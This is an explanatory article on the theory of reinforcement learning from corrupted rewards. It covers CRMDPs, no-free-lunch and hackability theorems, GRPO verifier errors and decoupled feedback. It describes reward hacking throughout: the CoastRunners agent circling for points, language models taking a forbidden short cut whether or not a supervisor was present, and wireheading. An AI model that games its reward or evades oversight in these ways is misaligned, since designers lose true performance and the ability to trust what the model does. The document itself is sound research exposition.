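# Theoretical limits on learning from corrupted or perturbed rewards

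## True reward, observed reward and the ways they come apart

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the learner) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Textbook theory assumes that the reward measures what the designers want, but often it does not, because sensors fail, human raters disagree, scoring programs have bugs, and some people gain from falsifying the data. Research on corrupted or perturbed rewards studies when a learner can still find good behaviour despite these problems, and how much extra experience it needs. Much of the recent work concerns language models, which developers now often train on rewards that another program computes.

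### States, actions, policies and regret

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a starting state. In one of the environments, a boat race, the state is the boat's position on a square track of eight cells around a wall, and the actions are left, right, up and down. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The boat race is deterministic, and a move into a wall leaves the boat where it was. Four of the cells carry an arrow pointing clockwise. Under the reward function, as *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*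 (2026) describes it, the boat loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. A lapping policy always moves clockwise, while a shuttling policy steps onto an arrow cell, steps back off and repeats. In eight steps each policy enters an arrow cell four times, so each collects 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. But the designers wanted the boat to go round the track, and the environment keeps a separate score that the learner does not observe. This score rises by one point for each clockwise move and falls by one for each counter-clockwise move, so eight steps of lapping score 8 and eight steps of shuttling score 0.

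The hidden score is the true reward, the reward the designers intend. The points that reach the learner are the observed reward. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects, on average, than the best policy for the same environment. Over an episode of 100 steps, lapping earns 100 in true reward and shuttling earns nothing, so the regret of shuttling is 100. Both policies earn 50 in observed reward, so a learner could not tell them apart by comparing those totals.

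Many learners improve their policy with policy gradient methods, which store the policy as adjustable numbers and shift them a little after each batch of trials. Suppose the boat is on an arrow cell and either goes on or turns back, and that it turns back with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the adjustable number. The boat turns back and then collects one point more than it usually does from that cell, perhaps because it has rarely found the next arrow so far. This surplus is the advantage, and it is calculated from the observed reward, not the true reward. The update adds to *z* the product of a learning rate, the advantage, and the slope of log *p*, which is 1 − *p*. With *p* at 0.5, a learning rate of 0.2 and an advantage of 1, *z* moves from 0 to 0.1 and *p* rises to about 0.525. An advantage of −1 would have lowered *p* to about 0.475.

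### The boat that circled for points

The small race imitates a real case reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, people try to finish a boat race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The OpenAI researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

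DeepMind (2020) described the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make the final goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some fixed value attached to the states. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, a boat that returned to its starting point would then gain no net shaping reward. The CoastRunners targets were not potential-based, because they rewarded the boat again on every circuit.

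CoastRunners is therefore a worse case than the gridworld, where the observed reward only fails to separate a good policy from a useless one. In CoastRunners the useless policy gets the highest observed reward, so the better a learner maximises the score, the more certain it is to lose the race. The true reward also depends on the designers. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that it might be the boat's final position or its finishing time.

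*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the gridworld into text to test language models, showing them the grid and the available actions but not the goal. Episodes ran for 50 steps, in which a boat can collect about 25 observed points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07 observed points and 48.42 hidden points. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 observed and 12.66 hidden, and in one episode it settled into a loop between two cells after step 36. Its low observed score weakens the evidence that it was exploiting the observed reward. Not knowing the goal also explains part of the failures, since Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when the researchers told it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation, based on reinforcement learning with smaller models, is that a model locks into a locally rewarding habit before it finds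 the better policy.

### Three models of a wrong reward

Any theorem about learning from wrong rewards has to state how the observed reward relates to the true one. Most of the literature uses one of three models, which differ sharply in what a learner can infer from its data.

*Random error with fixed rates.* Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that rewards flip at random with fixed probabilities that are the same in every state. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, and 10% of true ones are observed as zeros and 20% of true zeros as ones. An action with a true average reward of 0.6 then has an observed average of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62, and an action with a true average of 0.5 has an observed average of 0.55. The better action still has the higher average, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. A learner that knows the two rates can recover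 the true average exactly: (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.6. Without the rates, it can still rank the two actions given enough trials, provided that the rates add up to less than 1. In multi-step tasks where episodes can differ in length, a policy that only prolongs the episode may look good until the learner corrects for the error, because a step with a true reward of 0 has an observed average of 0.2.

*Adversarial corruption with a limited total.* An adversary may also choose the errors on purpose. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, studied this in a bandit, which is an MDP with a single state and several actions, or arms, each with its own fixed distribution of rewards. One of their examples is click fraud, in which bots call up a competitor's advertisement again and again without clicking on it, so that it looks worthless. In each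 round the following happens:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. Chance draws a true reward for every arm.
3. The adversary, who knows these draws and the learner's past choices, may replace any of them.
4. The learner draws an arm and sees the reward that now stands there.

The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the corruption budget *C* caps the sum of these amounts over the whole run. (Lykouris and colleagues count regret in the rewards as they stand after the changes. That figure differs from regret in true reward by at most 2*C*.)

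Under this model, corruption can distort an arm's average reward less as the learner collects more rewards from that arm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *C* is 20, the adversary can push the average of an arm's first 20 rewards anywhere in the range, but it can shift an average over 2,000 rewards by no more than 0.01. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes the same dilution, at the rate *C*/*t* after *t* rounds. Early decisions are more vulnerable. As Lykouris and colleagues point out, a standard algorithm that permanently discards arms as soon as they look inferior can lose the best arm because of a few corrupted rewards at the start. An adversary who acts after seeing which action the learner has drawn is harder to resist, because it can save its budget for the rounds in which a rare action comes up, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret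 for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) explains. Many learners divide a reward by the probability of the action to make up for its rarity, and for an action with probability 0.01 this multiplies any corruption by 100.

The CoastRunners agent received misleading points on every circuit of the lagoon, so the total error grew for as long as the agent played, and no fixed budget *C* bounds it.

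Some reward errors are tied to particular states or behaviours and are the same each time. Everitt and colleagues formalise this as a corrupt reward MDP, an ordinary MDP with an added function that turns true rewards into observed ones, state by state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it reads the maximum. Averaging over repeated showers doesn't help, because the robot would observe the same reward whether the shower was the best place in the house or merely broke the sensor. To distinguish the two, the robot needs an assumption about where errors can occur, or information from somewhere other than the shower.

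The gap between observed and true reward can remain even when the agent can see its cause. In another of the gridworlds, the agent can take a short cut across a forbidden cell and is punished for it only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Çağatan and Zhao found that all four models they tested took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward against 13.39 in true reward. A learner could notice that the punishment comes and goes, but it could not work out from the rewards alone whether the supervised or the unsupervised episodes reflect what the designers want.

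### Verifiers and the GRPO advantage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. In the terms above, the question (the prompt) is the state, the model is the policy, and the whole response is a single action, because the reward arrives only at the end. The model samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and a verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0, usually by comparing its final answer with an answer key or by running its code against a set of tests. Verifiers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and that tests can pass an incorrect program.

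The usual way to turn these marks into a policy-gradient update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its formula for the advantage of a response is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Earlier methods trained an additional model, typically about as large as the language model being trained, to estimate the usual reward for a prompt. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model, and later work used GRPO with verifiers that give 0 or 1. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when every response has the same reward.

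Suppose three of the eight responses in a group are right, and the verifier wrongly rewards one of the other five. Four responses now have reward 1, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. With a correct verifier, the mean would be 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484.

| Responses | True reward | Observed reward | Advantage with a correct verifier | Advantage with the false positive |
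|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| 1 wrong, rewarded by mistake | 0 | 1 | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

The update now reinforces the wrong response exactly as strongly as the right ones, and the right ones receive less than they should. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the standard deviation, a convention that *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. The advantages in the last column then become ±0.94.)

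A false positive does more damage on a hard prompt. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier rewards one of them, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the advantage of the rewarded response is +2.65. With a correct verifier, every advantage in that group would have been zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages are generally larger in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

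### Error rates and Youden's index

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it rewards, and its false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it fails to reward. In the group of three right and five wrong responses, these rates are 1 in 5 and 0 in 3. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a verifier as a random channel with these two rates, the simplest form of the fixed-rate model above. Both rates depend on what counts as right. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designers want valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

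Youden's index, *J*, combines the two:

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

*J* equals the average observed reward of right responses minus that of wrong ones, so in the group of eight it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) put it on a scale from 1 (a perfect verifier) through 0 (no better than chance) to negative values, where wrong responses earn more on average than right ones. They argue that under random errors the sign of *J* decides whether training improves or degrades a model. A verifier that rewards everything has no false negatives but a *J* of 0. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements that include a set from 500 mathematics problems. On these, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, for a *J* of about 0.90, while a language model acting as verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives,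 for a *J* of about 0.50.

One value of *J* can describe a whole training run if the verifier's errors are random, but may not if they are systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random when its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The model cannot learn to produce or avoid such errors, so the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant during training. An error is systematic when its probability depends on something else about the question or response, such as the answer's format or a keyword, and the rates can then drift. If the verifier rejects correct answers in a certain format, the model may stop using that format, and the false-negative rate falls. If it rewards any response containing a certain word that the model already writes occasionally, each update can make the word more common. Gupta and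 Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

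## The 2017 impossibility results for corrupted rewards

According to Everitt and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers before 2017 mostly treated wrong rewards either as noise or as wireheading. Most reinforcement learning methods allowed for noise, meaning errors that cancel out on average. If each observed reward is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability, the average of 2,500 observations usually lies within 0.02 of the true reward, so the learner only needs more data. In wireheading, an agent takes over the channel that delivers its reward and sets the reward to its maximum. Ring and Orseau studied this in 2011, calling it self-delusion, and Bostrom and Yampolskiy wrote about it in 2014. In 2016, however, Amodei and colleagues argued that corrupt rewards would probably also affect much less capable systems.

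The errors in the CoastRunners agent's reward didn't cancel out, because the lagoon gave misleading points on every circuit. The agent also never interfered with the scoring. Everitt and colleagues proposed a single model that covers a badly designed score, a broken sensor, a hijacked reward channel and a learner that misreads its supervisor in certain situations.

### The corrupt reward MDP

A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) has finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The corruption function *f*, which distinguishes it from an ordinary MDP, gives the observed reward in each state:

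observed reward in state *s* = *f*(*s*, true reward in state *s*)

For the house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, *f* returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, *f* returns the true reward unchanged. A hijacked reward channel fits the same definition, since the observed reward is very wrong in the states where the agent controls the channel.

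The learner knows only the class of CRMDPs that it might face, not which one it is in. Its policy may use the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, so policies include every learning method that works from those data. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any CRMDP of the class.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half of the largest regret that any policy can suffer in the class. This holds for every starting state and every number of steps *t*. The proof pairs each CRMDP with a mirror image:

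1. Take any CRMDP in the class, with true rewards *r*(*s*) and corruption function *f*. Its mirror image has the same transitions, true rewards 1 − *r*(*s*), and a corruption function that returns *f*(*s*, 1 − *x*) for a true reward of *x*. The mirror image also belongs to the class, because the class contains all such functions.
2. In the mirror image, the observed reward in state *s* is *f*(*s*, 1 − (1 − *r*(*s*))), which equals *f*(*s*, *r*(*s*)). This is the observed reward in the original. The learner therefore receives the same data in both and behaves in the same way.
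3. At every step, the true rewards in the original and the mirror image add up to 1. If the policy collects *G* on average over *t* steps in the original, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror image.
4. Let *M* be the most that any policy can collect in the original, and *m* the least. In the mirror image, the most that any policy can collect is *t* − *m*.
5. The policy's regret is *M* − *G* in the original and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror image. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more.
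6. Now choose the CRMDP for which *M* − *m* is largest. That difference is the largest regret that any policy can suffer in the class, and every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half of it.

The smallest case has two states. Suppose the house robot can move freely between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. Either both observations are right, or both are wrong and the kitchen is the place to be. Over 100 steps, the robot's regret depends on how long it spends in the shower:

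| Steps in the shower | Regret if both observations are right | Regret if both are wrong | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The largest possible regret is 100, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 50, and a robot that divides its time equally achieves this bound.

With more states, the limit is worse than the factor of one half suggests. Suppose the robot can move freely among ten rooms, and consider ten CRMDPs. In each, a different room has a true reward of 1, the other nine have 0, and the corruption function makes all ten rooms look alike. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards across the ten cases add up to 1 at each step, so its average regret is 0.9 per step. A robot that picks rooms at random has a worst-case regret of exactly 0.9 per step. Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing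 that no agent can outperform a random one without some knowledge of the corruption.

They also call the result unsurprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true reward. The proof depends on the class being unrestricted. If the designers can guarantee that the observed reward in the kitchen is correct, the class no longer includes the mirror image in which the kitchen's reward is reversed.

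### Assumptions that limit the corruption

If the observed reward never differed from the true reward by more than a small amount ε, a learner that maximised the observed reward would lose at most 2ε per step. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all of their examples violate it. In the shower and lagoon examples, the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero or close to it.

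They limit the number of corrupt states instead. The designers have made sure that the observed reward is correct in a set of safe states, for example when the agent is back in the laboratory. All other states are risky, and at most *q* of them are corrupt.

Their negative result also assumes that the environment is easy, in the following sense:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it cannot fall into a trap.
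- The agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

The last condition excludes cases in which only one state has any value and corruption makes it look worthless. The authors acknowledge that the ability to stay put is unrealistic outside bandits and toy problems. But failure under such favourable conditions is a stronger negative result than failure in a hard environment.

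### Two corrupt states are enough

Even under all of these assumptions, two natural kinds of learner can do badly. Everitt and colleagues prove that if two or more risky states may be corrupt, there is a class of CRMDPs in which both learners have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of risky states. This is 0.9 with ten risky states and 0.99 with a hundred.

The first learner maximises the observed reward. Suppose there are ten risky states, the learner can move to any of them at any step, and the rewards are as follows:

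| State | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9, rising by 0.1 | the same as observed |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The learner tries every state and settles in state 10, where it earns a true reward of 0.1 per step instead of the 1.0 it could have earned in state 1. The example satisfies every assumption, since only two states are corrupt and the ten true rewards are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0.

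The second learner is Bayesian and accounts for possible reward corruption. It starts with a prior probability for each CRMDP in the class and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. Because it uses the observed reward only as evidence, it has no incentive to seek out a broken sensor.

But after visiting all ten states, it has all the evidence it will ever get, and it has to settle somewhere. Suppose its prior makes it suspicious of perfect scores, so that it avoids state 10 and prefers state 9, with an observed reward of 0.9. The class also contains a CRMDP with the same ten observed rewards in which state 9 has a true reward of 0.1, state 1 has a true reward of 1.0, and the observations in the other eight states are correct. In that CRMDP the learner stays in state 9 indefinitely and again loses 0.9 per step.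 The same construction works for any other favourite. (If the favourite is state 1, no corruption is needed, because the CRMDP in which all the observed rewards are correct already gives it 0.1 per step.)

The proof requires that, for at least one CRMDP in the class, the learner's prior gives one state a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the learner has observed the reward of every state. Everitt and colleagues note that nearly all priors meet this condition, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero, but some highly uniform priors do not.

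If the robot with two rooms has a uniform prior, it gives equal probability to "both observations are right" and "both are wrong". It then expects a reward of 0.5 from each room and has no reason to prefer either. If it chooses by tossing a coin at each step, its regret over 100 steps is 50 whether the observations are right or wrong. If it instead gives a probability of 51% to "both are right", it stays in the shower, and its regret is 100 when both are wrong.

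The robot has still made the better choice under its own prior, because it expects to lose 49 by staying in the shower and 50 by tossing coins. A Bayesian learner always minimises expected regret under its prior, so if the prior matches how often sensors really fail, no other learner does better on average. The theorem shows that the reward data cannot correct a bad prior. It does not apply if the designers know exactly how the observed reward depends on the true one, because they can then undo the errors and give the learner the correct reward.

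### Partial identifiability

A quantity is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of possible values but not to a single one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of reward functions that fit the data the feasible set. They mainly study learning rewards from demonstrations or from comparisons between behaviours, but their framework accepts any information that restricts the true reward, so it also suits corrupted rewards.

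Suppose a learner observes a reward of 0 in the first of two states and 1 in the second, every reward is 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues list three possible pairs of true rewards: (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The pair (1, 0) is impossible because both states would have to be corrupt. The learner therefore cannot identify the true rewards, but it can act without risking regret by staying in the second state, which is optimal in all three cases.

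Many reward-learning methods don't take advantage of this. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most of them pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and optimise it as if it were the true one. In the two-state case, such a method might pick (0, 0), under which every policy is equally good, and then stay in the first state. If the true rewards are (0, 1), it loses 1 per step. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option whose worst loss over the whole feasible set is smallest, and they use that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. In the example, that loss is 0. If both states may be corrupt, (1, 0) becomes possible again, the best option is to divide the time equally, and the worst loss is 0.5 per step, which equals the bound from the no-free-lunch theorem.

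More data shrink the feasible set only if the errors vary between visits to the same state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies an adversary that corrupts some of the rewards a learner receives. If rewards are otherwise deterministic and most of the observations for each state and action are correct, the median observation is the true reward. In a CRMDP, every observation from a corrupt state is wrong, so the median is wrong too. The 2025 paper also proves a limit for noisy rewards. Like the mirror-image argument, its proof uses two MDPs with different optimal values but the same distribution of observed rewards.

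### How much the worst case matters

A common objection to such results is that the classes are too broad. Nobody expects a reward function to be wrong in an arbitrary way, and in the ten-state example the corruption falls on exactly the state the learner prefers, as if someone had placed it there to do harm.

Random errors would seldom cause this. If 2 of 1,000 states are corrupt and their observed rewards are spread over the same range as the others', the chance that one of them has the highest observed reward is 1 in 500. But if a sensor short-circuits to its maximum, a single such state is enough to put a wrong reward at the top, and a learner that maximises the observed reward finds that state even without an adversary. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are precisely those the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were spread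 at random.

They tested this in a gridworld with 25 cells. One cell had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Depending on the version, one, two or four goal cells had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining cells had 0.1. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. It chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. After a million steps, its average observed reward was about 0.92 in all three versions, while its average true reward was 0.009 with one goal cell, 0.031 with two and 0.009 with four. Adding goal cells made little difference because the corrupt cell still had the highest observed reward. The researchers designed the grid this way, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

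The result for learners that maximise the observed reward describes a failure that happens in practice, as CoastRunners showed. The result for Bayesian learners is less worrying, because it requires the learner to have a prior that is wrong about the state it prefers most. Both results leave room for the two remedies the same paper proposes, which are additional sources of information about the reward and deliberate randomness in the choice of states.

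### Proxy rewards that nobody can hack

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns what a learner can infer. Designers face a related problem before learning starts. They must choose a reward to train on, and they would like to know that increasing it can't make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call the chosen reward a proxy, and describe the observed and true rewards of a CRMDP as exactly analogous to the proxy and the true reward.

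Under their definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if one policy has a higher value than another under the proxy but a lower value under the true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may assign two policies equal value when the true reward does not, but it never reverses their order.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. Small changes in the true rewards can make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy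 is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

When every room is worth 1, the proxy that ignores the kitchen goes from unhackable to hackable if the robot can act at random, cleaning each room with some probability. A robot that cleans each room with probability 0.5 gets a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 1.5. If it changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.5 for the other two rooms and 0.3 for the kitchen, its proxy reward rises to 1.1 but its true reward falls to 1.4.

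Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on unhackable proxy rewards that holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

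The proof uses visit counts, the expected number of times that a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the counts. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Points with equal value under a reward function lie on a flat surface, with higher values on one side and lower values on the other. Any policy in the open set lies on one such surface for the proxy and one for the true reward. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at that policy, and some nearby points have a higher proxy value and a lower true value. Small changes in the action probabilities can reach every nearby point, so these points are real policies and the pair is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same surfaces as the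 true reward. It must also rank the policies in the same order, since the reverse order would be hackable.

The theorem still applies if the designers consider only policies within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the theorem as a special case of a broader one, which also covers learners with the correct reward but a wrong model of the environment's transitions.

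#### Finite sets of policies and the 2026 correction

With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, unhackable proxies can exist. The proof by Skalse and colleagues gradually changes the true reward function into its negative. This eventually reverses every preference, so at some point a strict preference must first become a tie. The reward function at that point ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently and reverses no pair, so it is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

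The original theorem required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. For example, suppose a robot has one room to clean and three policies: never clean, clean half the time, and always clean. If cleaning is worth *r*, their values are 0, *r*/2 and *r*. A positive *r* ranks them in one order, a negative *r* reverses it, and *r* = 0 makes all three equal. No reward function can tie just two of them, so every proxy is equivalent, hackable or useless.

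With two rooms and three policies, one that cleans nothing, one that cleans only the attic and one that cleans only the bedroom, the visit counts no longer lie on a line. If the true rewards are 1 for the attic and 2 for the bedroom, a proxy that gives 1 for each room scores the attic-only and bedroom-only policies equally and is unhackable. The 2026 paper calls the missing condition a minor oversight that does not affect the wider conclusions. This seems right, since sets of policies whose visit counts all lie on one line are rare and easy to exclude.

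Even where unhackable proxies exist, there may be few of them. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions. Its four deterministic policies have 24 possible strict orderings, of which reward functions can produce only 12. In each of the 12, an unhackable proxy can tie only two of the six pairs of policies, and only one pair at a time, unless it makes all four policies equal. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of the paper for the Alignment Forum, Skalse adds that the finite-set result is unlikely to help much in practice. The unhackable proxy it provides is essentially the true reward with a small perturbation, so designers would already need to know the true reward almost exactly.

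#### Weaker definitions

The 2022 theorem partly answers the objection about broad classes, because it applies to every proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward, without needing an adversary to choose one. But it does not measure how much true reward is lost. The definition treats the cleaning robot's loss of 0.1 out of 1.5 the same as a disaster, and Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. They give the example that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy will also not necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

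*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares policies with a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Small losses relative to the best policy no longer count as hacking, provided the resulting policy is at least as good as the base policy.

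The construction with two corrupt states still counts as hacking under this definition. Suppose there are 100 states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1.00, and the states with the highest and lowest observed rewards have their true rewards swapped. Under a base policy that visits all states equally often, the correlation between observed and true reward is 0.88, and the average true reward is 0.505. A learner that maximises the observed reward earns a true reward of only 0.01. A high correlation under the base policy therefore does not prevent hacking, because the base policy spends only 2% of its time in the two corrupt states, while the learner spends all of its time in one of them.

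Positive results are also possible when the standard is a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward function earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, although the repaired reward may still rank some pairs of policies incorrectly.

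## Decoupled feedback and deliberate randomness

The house robot observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it cannot use readings from the kitchen to detect the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. They propose two remedies, which are to give the learner feedback about states it is not currently in and to make it choose at random among many states with high observed rewards.

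### Feedback from another state

Decoupled feedback about a state reaches the learner while it is in a different state. In the formal version, a learner in state *s* sees at each step the name of a randomly drawn state *s′* and the reward of *s′* as it appears from *s*. The reward is blank when the learner cannot assess *s′* from *s*. An ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which the reward is blank unless *s′* = *s*.

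The two-state case from the discussion of partial identifiability, with rewards of 0 or 1 and at most one corrupt state, shows the difference.

| Kind of feedback | Rewards of states 1 and 2 as seen from state 1 | The same, as seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, a report is wrong only if the learner receives it in a corrupt state. If the true rewards were anything other than (0, 1), the learner would receive at least one wrong report in each state, so both states would have to be corrupt.

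The learner was lucky here, because the two reports agreed. If it had instead seen (0, 1) from state 1 and (1, 1) from state 2, one of the states would have to be corrupt, but the data wouldn't show which, so the true reward of state 1 could be 0 or 1. A report from a third state would settle which value is correct.

### Majority voting

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that at most *q* risky states are corrupt and that every report the learner receives in any other state, safe or risky, is correct. The learner can then find a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states in total.

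If the learner has a report of a state's reward from a safe state, it believes that report. Otherwise it has more than 2*q* reports, of which at most *q* are wrong. At least *q* + 1 are therefore correct, and these agree because they all equal the true reward. The learner can then take the majority value without knowing which states are corrupt. With *q* = 2, five observing states are enough because at least three report the true reward, while four might split two against two.

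The paper notes that a learner could manage with slightly fewer reports by excluding corrupt states as it finds them. If *q* is 1 and the vote on the kitchen's reward exposes the shower as corrupt, the learner can trust every other room, so one report from any of them is enough.

The learner still has to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues bound the time this takes when the learner picks every action at random. Let *D* be the diameter of the environment, the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get between the two states hardest to connect.

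1. For any target state, some policy reaches it within *D* steps on average. It therefore arrives within 2*D* steps at least half of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed *D*.
2. With |*A*| actions to choose from, a random explorer happens to copy this policy for 2*D* steps with probability 1/|*A*|^(2*D*). In each stretch of 2*D* steps it reaches the target with a probability of at least half that, so it needs at most 4*D*|*A*|^(2*D*) steps on average.
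3. On each visit, the feedback concerns the state that the learner wants to know about with probability 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of states. It therefore needs |*S*| visits on average.
4. There are |*S*|² pairs of an observing state and an observed state, so the whole exploration takes at most 4*D*|*A*|^(2*D*)|*S*|³ steps on average.

The bound grows with the cube of the number of states and exponentially with the diameter. With ten states and four actions, it is about 49 million steps for a diameter of 3 and about 400 billion for a diameter of 6. Nearly all of these steps come from exploring without knowing the layout. A learner that knew the layout could go straight to each state, and the same calculation would give a few thousand steps for a diameter of 3.

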